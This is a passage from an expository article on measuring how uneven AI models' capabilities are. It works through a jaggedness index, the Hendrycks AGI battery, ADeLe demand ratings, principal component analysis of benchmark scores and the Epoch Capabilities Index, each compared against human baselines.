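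*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that most reasoning models did worse on factual questions than the models they were built from. OpenAI had reported a similar problem with its o3 model. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception and did better, although the two papers used different tests. Models trained with only supervised fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning became less factual, while those trained with both became more factual. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes the effect of using both as still under debate.

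Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies change the data and other parts of training at the same time. In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on a hallucination test from 35.7% to 40.7%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 2.3%. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model less truthful, but it can if the reward doesn't penalize false statements, as happened with the medical rubrics in the previous section. The released models in these comparisons are more than a year old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

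### What small models can show about large ones

These experiments are good evidence that training on mathematics and code can change other skills, but they are a poor guide to how large the effects are in leading models. Most used models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a few thousand training examples. Several started from models that, unlike leading models, had not yet learned to follow instructions or format their answers, which probably exaggerated the transfer.

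Most of the experiments also used Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which Qwen's mathematics scores improved even when the rewards were random, though this effect was much weaker in other model families. But experiments that train on a single subject probably understate what developers can achieve with a mixture. The AIME results suggest that larger models may also benefit more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

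*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the scale of leading models. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where the model has to build complete systems over several hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one, although its training had included no tasks that long. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so they had an interest in a good result.

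Much of the improvement seems to have come from working more carefully. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the cases the researchers read, the trained model was better at checking every requirement and preserving features that already worked. These habits might help outside programming. Earlier work by the same group found some evidence of transfer from office tasks to programming, with training on office tasks raising a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. But all six benchmarks for Kimi were coding tests, so they don't measure how training affected its writing, factual recall or vision.

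## Measuring one model's unevenness against human performance

Raw scores can't show how uneven a model is, because ten points may be a small difference between people on one test and a large one on another. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose converting every score into human standard deviations and summarising the spread of the results in one number, the jaggedness index (J). Their worked example uses only two tests, but it shows how the index works and several ways it can mislead.

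### Calculating the index

The calculation starts with a list of tasks and data on how well people do each one. The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary around their average. A model's score x on a task becomes

z = (x − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z-score of +1 is one standard deviation above the human average, and −1 is one below it. Next, any z-score above a limit C becomes C, and any below −C becomes −C. This step, called clipping, stops one enormous strength or weakness from dominating the result. Morris and colleagues suggest a limit of 3. J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks:

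J = √[ Σ(z − average z)² / N ]

J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people at every task, and it can't be larger than C.

The example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles:

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 |
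| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | +0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z-score is 0.49. Both of its scores lie 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. (With two tasks, J is always half the gap between the z-scores.) Gemini 3 Pro has a higher average, 1.38, and a smaller J, 0.91. The newer model is more even on these two tests because it improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

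Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not endorse the two benchmarks. They leave it to later research to estimate J for real models on a proper list of tasks.

### Why J falls as tests saturate

J had little room to rise between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks on AIME, so its z-score could increase by at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1. Almost any large improvement would have narrowed the gap, even if the newer model had gained far more at mathematics too hard for AIME to test.

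Full marks on both tests give z-scores of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, and a J of 0.47. J is above 0 because the best possible AIME score is more standard deviations from the human average than the best possible ARC-AGI-1 score. Any model with full marks on both tests has this same J, however uneven it is on harder tasks. A model with full marks on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7 on AIME would have a J of 0, and would seem to become more jagged if it then learned to solve the remaining AIME problems.

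Leading models soon came close to this ceiling. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts per puzzle. That is a z-score of 1.15, so later models can gain at most 0.42.

Harder tests would raise the ceiling, but most people would score close to zero, with little variation. Before November 2026, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so everyone would have scored 0 on a test that consisted of proving it. The human standard deviation would also have been 0, and calculating a z-score would have required dividing by zero.

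Errors in the tests also affect J. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 2% of questions invalid on one mathematics benchmark and 42% on GSM8K. A model that has the skill being tested can still lose marks on invalid questions, and the loss would appear in J as a weakness. Chance also matters when a test is short. One more or one fewer right answer on AIME changes the z-score by 0.29 and J by 0.14.

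### What clipping hides

Clipping at 3 makes no difference in the Gemini example, since neither test allows a z-score that high. It would matter on tests where higher z-scores are possible. If a model is 4 standard deviations above the human mean on one task and 10 above it on another, clipping reduces both z-scores to 3, so J is 0 and shows no unevenness. Without clipping, J would be 3.

J would not change if a model went from 3 to 10 standard deviations above people at finding software vulnerabilities, even though Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J could be an early sign of safety problems.

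They also suggest setting C at the human 99th or 99.9th percentile, which corresponds to 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations in a normal distribution. That makes the limit easier to interpret but hides just as much. They also propose the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. A single extreme score barely affects it, so it would also understate a single extreme strength. Finding such strengths requires the unclipped score for each task.

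### How the number of tasks changes J

Replacing one mathematics test with several can change J even if the model stays the same. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 1.99 on any mathematics test. If p is the share of the tests that cover mathematics, J equals the gap between its two z-scores multiplied by √[p(1 − p)]:

| Tests on the list | J |
|---|---|
| One of mathematics, one of puzzles | 1.50 |
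| Three of mathematics, one of puzzles | 1.30 |
| Nine of mathematics, one of puzzles | 0.90 |

With nine mathematics tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks as even as Gemini 3 Pro did in the original example.

Splitting a domain can also increase J by revealing differences inside it. Suppose a model has a z-score of 1 for both mathematics and vision, so J is 0. If the vision score is the average of 3 for describing pictures and −1 for reading clocks, listing those two skills separately raises J to 1.63. Two models' J scores can therefore be compared only if both models took exactly the same tests, and a J published without its task list means very little.

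### Which people to compare with

The Gemini example compares the model with two different groups of people. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME baseline as expert, since the competition is by invitation, but they compare the ARC-AGI-1 scores with a general human average. Part of the gap between the z-scores therefore comes from comparing the model with experts in mathematics but with average people on puzzles.

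Suppose instead that the mathematics baseline came from ordinary adults, who averaged half a mark on AIME with a standard deviation of one mark. Both Gemini models would score more than 12 standard deviations above that average, and clipping would reduce both scores to 3. J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

J can also fall when the baseline changes from ordinary adults to experts. Suppose a model is 0.5 standard deviations above the average adult at recognising emotions and 3 above at programming, but 0.5 below the average professional programmer. J is 1.25 if ordinary adults are the baseline for both skills, and 0.50 if professionals are the baseline for programming.

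Morris and colleagues see uses for comparing models with both ordinary adults and experts. Data on ordinary adults may be easier to get, while experts are a better comparison for practical skills that affect safety or the economy. A security agency, for example, would want to know how a model compares with expert programmers.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the single baseline for every task. These adults would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions and tools. A model's profile would show what percentage of them it beats at each of ten mental faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition.

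Percentages like these are easier to understand than standard deviations, and they don't assume that human scores follow a normal distribution. But a model that beats everyone in the sample can't score any higher. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems. They don't profile a real model, because they think existing tests have large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition. They are developing new tests with other researchers.

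Human baselines also help readers make sense of scales built only from AI results, where a capability score such as 2.54 is otherwise hard to interpret. For this reason, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human baselines to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the next section describes.

### Which tasks to include

Morris and colleagues consider three possible lists: human cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the tasks people actually use AI for.

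Psychologists usually divide cognitive abilities into about ten to twenty broad groups, few enough to show in one chart but enough to reveal most of a model's strengths and weaknesses. But nobody has established what an AI's score for, say, memory implies about its usefulness at work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) tries to make that connection. Every system tested had a similarly shaped profile, with language, factual memory and social cognition among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest, and the systems differed mainly in overall level. If that holds more widely, an employer can't avoid a weakness simply by switching to another model.

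Practical skills such as writing and coding are easier for users to interpret, and many already have benchmarks. But the list of skills could be almost any length. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A full list is unwieldy, and shortening it requires choices that can change J in the ways shown above. The right list may also change as AI changes jobs and education.

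Records of how people use AI may be most useful to policymakers because they show which tasks matter to people. But these records lag behind what models can do, and the value of a task varies with time and place. As Gans pointed out, people also stop giving an AI the tasks it fails, so a list drawn from usage would probably contain fewer of those tasks and make the model look more even than it is.

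Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with how uneven it seems to its users. A large difference could mean that people don't know how to get good answers from the model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble real tasks.

The ADeLe Team, whose different method is described below, thinks the initial choice of list matters less than testing whether the list predicts how models perform. That seems a good standard for choosing between the lists, but nobody has yet applied it to J.

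### People are uneven too

Almost no one would have a J of 0, because the index measures differences from the average person's profile. Someone who is good at mathematics and average at puzzles, for example, doesn't match that profile. Morris and colleagues do not give the range of J among individuals, so their example can't show whether either Gemini model is more uneven than a typical person.

For two tests, the answer depends on how closely people's scores on them are related. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test says nothing about the other, while a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. If human scores follow a normal distribution, and the same people take both tests, the results are:

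| Correlation between tests | Average person's J | People with J of 0.91 or more | People with J of 1.50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 7% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.005% | Almost none |

Gemini 3 Pro's J of 0.91 would be unremarkable if the two skills were uncorrelated in people, since one person in five would be at least as uneven. If the correlation were 0.9, only about one person in 20,000 would be. J does not account for this correlation, so it treats a gap between algebra and geometry the same as a gap between algebra and singing. An index that gave more weight to gaps between closely related skills would better reflect what people find strange about AI.

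The objection is right that unevenness alone doesn't distinguish AI from people. AI differs from people in which skills go together. *On Jaggedness* points out that human institutions have not adapted to AI's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Employers know that a good accountant may be a bad manager, and they use interviews, references and qualifications to help find out. They have much less experience with an AI system that can prove a theorem but can't tell whether a shelf has room for two more books.

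### Ten abilities from human psychology

The best-known attempt to profile AI using human abilities comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100:

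| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Main gaps in GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Finding patterns, inferring unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Invented facts |
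| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, searching a scene |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reactions, comparisons, using a pointer |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The official page for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still lists scores only for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, so the total of 57 is a poor measure of what leading models can do at the end of 2026.

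The battery lists tasks to try, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. To test long-term memory, for instance, an evaluator might show the AI a film and ask about the plot a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect evaluators to use the best tests available and judge for themselves whether the AI can do each task. This makes the battery harder to train for than a fixed benchmark, but two evaluators could give the same model different scores.

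#### What the battery can't measure

The battery reveals weaknesses better than strengths. GPT-5 scored the full 10 points in mathematics, and a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score the same.

It also lacks a measured human baseline. Burnell and colleagues criticise it and other earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI for lacking robust comparisons with people. A total of 100 is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean someone who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or musical rhythm. We can't know how much more uneven GPT-5 is than a person until people take the same tests.

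The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, although no individual score fell. This standard deviation resembles J but isn't the same, because a point on this battery doesn't represent a fixed difference between people.

#### Adding up the scores

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They note that a system could score 90 while being unable to form any long-term memories, and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. A geometric mean has the opposite problem. It multiplies the scores, so GPT-4 and GPT-5, which both score 0 for storing memories, would each get a total of 0, hiding all the progress between them.

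Weighting the categories equally is also a choice. GPT-5 lost 43 points, 13 of them on working memory and speed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that these two categories, though useful for describing people, reveal little about AI systems. If they are right, nearly a third of GPT-5's shortfall comes from applying human categories to an AI system.

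*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten abilities come from an existing theory, so a developer can't drop a weak one after seeing the results. It also notes that the definition does not state whether an AI passes if it can do a task only when prompted.

#### Whether tools count

A model's profile can depend heavily on the software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that compensate for a weakness. For example, developers can include a whole project's documents in every input, which partly makes up for the model's inability to remember them. A search tool can similarly reduce the number of invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such methods hide weaknesses and break down on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

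Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together, and that a model tested alone may perform differently from the product people use. They accept the odd consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone gives it better tools, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

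Both approaches are reasonable, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to use an AI product needs to know what it can do with its tools, while a researcher trying to explain a failure needs to know which part caused it. J could also be measured either way. Morris and colleagues define it by comparing a model with people working unaided, and suggest that measuring complete systems could reveal more about safety and ease of use.

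### Rating what each question demands

J and the AGI battery both give a model one score per task or ability, which is little help in predicting which questions it will get right. Zhou and colleagues developed a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) that instead rates how much of each ability a question requires, then finds the level at which a model begins to fail.

The ratings use 18 scales, each from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as natural science. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. Time matters because ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, although they require no more skill at arithmetic.

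GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written guide for each scale. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. However, the five raters had helped to write the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

#### From ratings to abilities

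Zhou and colleagues plot how often a model succeeds at each level of a demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability for that demand is the level where the curve crosses 50%. They include a question at a given level only if none of its other demands is higher, so that a mistake caused by hard arithmetic, for example, does not count as a failure of chemistry knowledge.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions included, but that percentage depends on how many of them were hard. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

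Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can also explain why the model fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2, and its strength on the third scale won't help.

Among 15 models, larger ones tended to know more. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and understanding what people think, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. All 15 had come out by early 2025, so these profiles describe older models.

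#### Testing the predictions

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly. When they compared a random question the model got right with a random one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A fine-tuned language model that read the full questions did equally well, but it took about 300 hours to train for each model, while the ratings-based predictor took four seconds once the ratings existed.

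On unfamiliar tasks, the ratings scored 81% and the language model 79%. On entirely unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings fell to 75%, with most of the decline among reasoning models. This is a concern because today's leading models also reason before they answer.

These results support the ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor learned from the ratings and each model's past answers without using the 18 ability scores. The method will usually predict success on a question that places low demands on every ability, so failures on apparently easy questions will tend to appear as prediction errors.

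The ratings also cast doubt on the labels used in other profiles. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks demand with what their designers said they test, and gave nine of them a validity score of 0%. A test of "reasoning" may also require a lot of specialist knowledge, so a low score doesn't prove that the model reasons badly, though J would still count it as a weakness in reasoning.

#### How human difficulty enters the scales

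ADeLe's levels are supposed to reflect how rare an ability is among people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. If the levels were accurate, the unevenness of a model with an ability of 4 in one area and 2 in another would have a clear meaning. The model could solve problems that nearly everyone fails in the first area, but only moderately hard ones in the second. The scales also have no fixed maximum, so they avoid the ceiling that limits J.

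But Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many people could answer each question, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean about one person in 1,000 could answer it, but most children can by the age of five. If the levels mean different things on different scales, a model's profile can look more or less uneven than its abilities are.

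The choice of questions also limits what the first version can detect. Zhou and colleagues used only text benchmarks on which models at about GPT-4's level scored below 75%. This excluded pictures, where many of the simplest failures occur, and easy benchmarks on which models were mostly right but occasionally made surprising mistakes. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have since appeared and has asked other researchers to help extend the scales.

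## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or several

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number can predict many of a model's scores fairly accurately. This pattern mainly shows that the same tests are hard for most models, and it doesn't rule out jaggedness. If every model had the same large gap between mathematics and vision, scores on the two would still rise and fall together from one model to the next.

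### How closely the scores agree

A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the models' order on each test. If four models rank A, B, C, D on one test and B, A, C, D on another, the rank correlation is 0.8.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some of these correlations are rough, because a pair of benchmarks could have as few as five models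 in common.

### One large component

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a method for finding a few combinations of benchmark scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first step is usually to put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The first component is a weighted sum of each model's scores, with the weights chosen to make the sums vary as much as possible across models. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

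Suppose K benchmarks all have a correlation of r with one another. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. The first component weights the benchmarks equally and has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, so its share of the total is

[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations, each of them one model at one reasoning setting, across 12 benchmarks. The correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would capture 81%. A large first component therefore mostly restates that the correlations are high, and adds little evidence of its own.

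Studies differ on how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single factor explains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component captured 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method that sets aside variation specific to each test, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical share in tests of people.

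The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, perhaps because the analysis covered more varied tests, from understanding video to operating a computer. Every benchmark had a positive weight in the first component. The largest weights ranged only from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. No single subject dominated, so Epoch AI called the component "general capability".

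### The second component, "Claudiness"

Even random data produces some components, so a component has to be larger than chance would produce to mean much. Epoch AI generated random data of the same shape as its own and compared the two. The first component was far larger than anything in the random data, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These were the largest weights in the second component:

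| Benchmark | Skill | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

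A model scores high on this component if, given its overall level, it is better at agentic tasks (working through many steps using software) than at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's nickname, "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. A high score shows only that agentic tasks are a relative strength, so a high-scoring model may still be worse at them than GPT-5.

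*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) also found a second component, using 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Coding and long documents were at one end, and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end were Claude models, as in Epoch AI's analysis. But web search, an agentic task, was on the same side as mathematics here. The second component seems to reflect a real difference between companies' models, but exactly which skills it contrasts depends on the tests.

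#### Whether one ability causes the pattern

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

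Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The training experiments described earlier fall between the two possibilities, since practice in one subject often improved others, but unevenly. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know which benchmarks would be unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

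Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether human intelligence is one general ability or several. Krakauer separates the statistical fact that test scores correlate from the theory that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. Scores could also correlate because each test requires many small skills and different tests share some of them. Language models' scores could correlate for another reason, which is that the models learn from largely the same internet text.

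### Models from different years

Almost any two tests correlate when a sample mixes old and new models. Suppose half the models are old and half are new. On both a mathematics test and a vision test, the old models average 20% and the new ones 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each generation. Suppose also that the two scores are uncorrelated within each generation. The difference between generations adds a variance of 30² = 900 to each test, and the differences within a generation add 10² = 100. The correlation across the whole sample is therefore 900/1,000, or 0.9, even though it is zero among models of the same generation.

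Epoch AI warns that the range of models each benchmark covers affects the correlations it reports between benchmark scores. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, which would rank in a similar order on almost any test, while another covers only models released since December 2024.

Zhu tried to measure the effect of release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu subtracted from every score the part that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, the leading factor's share of the variance the tests shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This is a loose estimate because it rests on only 96 configurations, and the plausible range for the change ran from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

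Adjusting for release date also removes real improvements that developers made to newer models. The adjusted figure shows only whether models released at about the same time differ mainly in overall level, which is what someone choosing between current models needs to know. Zhu estimates that the general factor is still the largest after this adjustment, but that it explains less of the variation between models than the raw scores suggest.

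### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even if the models have not all been tested on the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what testing every model on every benchmark would have produced.

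The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

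| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well if they are close to its difficulty, but it saturates quickly. WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wider range.

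To see how the method links different tests, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the hard one and 88% on the easy one, so the formula puts their difficulties 20 points apart. Model B has taken only the easy one and scored 50%, which places its capability 20 points below A's. The formula predicts that B would score 12% on the hard benchmark. In practice, a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from every available score.

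Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI argues that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the formula. It compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This is a good reason to be careful with claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for deciding which of two models is more capable.

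#### Where one number fails

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but they used one because it was the simplest approach. It still works fairly well, with predictions that accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes pictures, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A highly specialised model can also get a low ECI even if it excels in its own field.

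Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these versions to revisit Claudiness and found that Claude's relative strength in software engineering remained in recent models. Its weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECIs.

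### Why a general factor does not rule out jaggedness

Suppose three models have the following scores, in human standard deviations from the human average:

| | Mathematics | Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | −3 | 4 |
| Model B | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Model C | +3 | −1 | 4 |

The correlation between mathematics and vision scores is exactly 1, and the first principal component captures all the variance. Yet relative to people, every model is four standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision, so each has a jaggedness index of 2.

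Correlation and PCA don't show this gap because both first subtract each test's average across the models. The average is +2 for mathematics and −2 for vision, so after the subtraction the three models score −1, 0 and +1 on both tests.

The ECI's difficulty ratings hide the same gap. Epoch AI notes that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI, not for people. If most models fail a vision test, the index rates it as difficult, even if a child could pass it. A model could therefore get exactly the score the ECI predicts on every benchmark and still be very jagged.

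Accurate predictions of benchmark scores don't remove the problem either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program that predicts a model's missing scores with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. It adjusts each prediction for how well models usually do on that benchmark, so it can correctly predict that a model will do badly at vision from other models' poor vision scores.

Models can also show no general factor and still be smooth. Suppose three models score 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in mathematics, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0 in vision. The correlation is −0.5, so these models show no general factor. But no model's two scores differ by more than 0.2, so all three are almost perfectly smooth by the human standard.

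A strong general factor is better evidence that different models have similar strengths and weaknesses. This fits the workplace study in the previous section, in which every system had a similarly shaped profile. The factor does not show whether that shared profile resembles a human one, because that comparison requires human scores.

### Four abilities, with people included

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added people to the ECI's single scale, but the tests that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Average people solve 77% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and three volunteers got almost everything right on VPCT. On GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on the other two tests. A single scale can't fit both orders of difficulty, so the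 lab's latest single-scale version leaves out eight tests that people find easy.

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four, and restored those tests. It treated nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models, ranging from average people to committees of experts. The expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities, and a₁ to a₄ are positive weights for how much each matters on the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, σ is the S-shaped curve from the ECI, and g is the score from guessing. On a test with four options per question, g is 25%, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty should score 62.5%, halfway between guessing and full marks.

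The program did not receive the four abilities in advance. It estimated them from the scores, and the lab then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

| Ability | Defining benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
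| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, other older tests | Below people, but without data on recent models |

Correlations between models can't show that the same systems beat every group of people on science but were still behind experts on abstract puzzles. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, for instance, the best model scored 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for people with doctorates in the subject.

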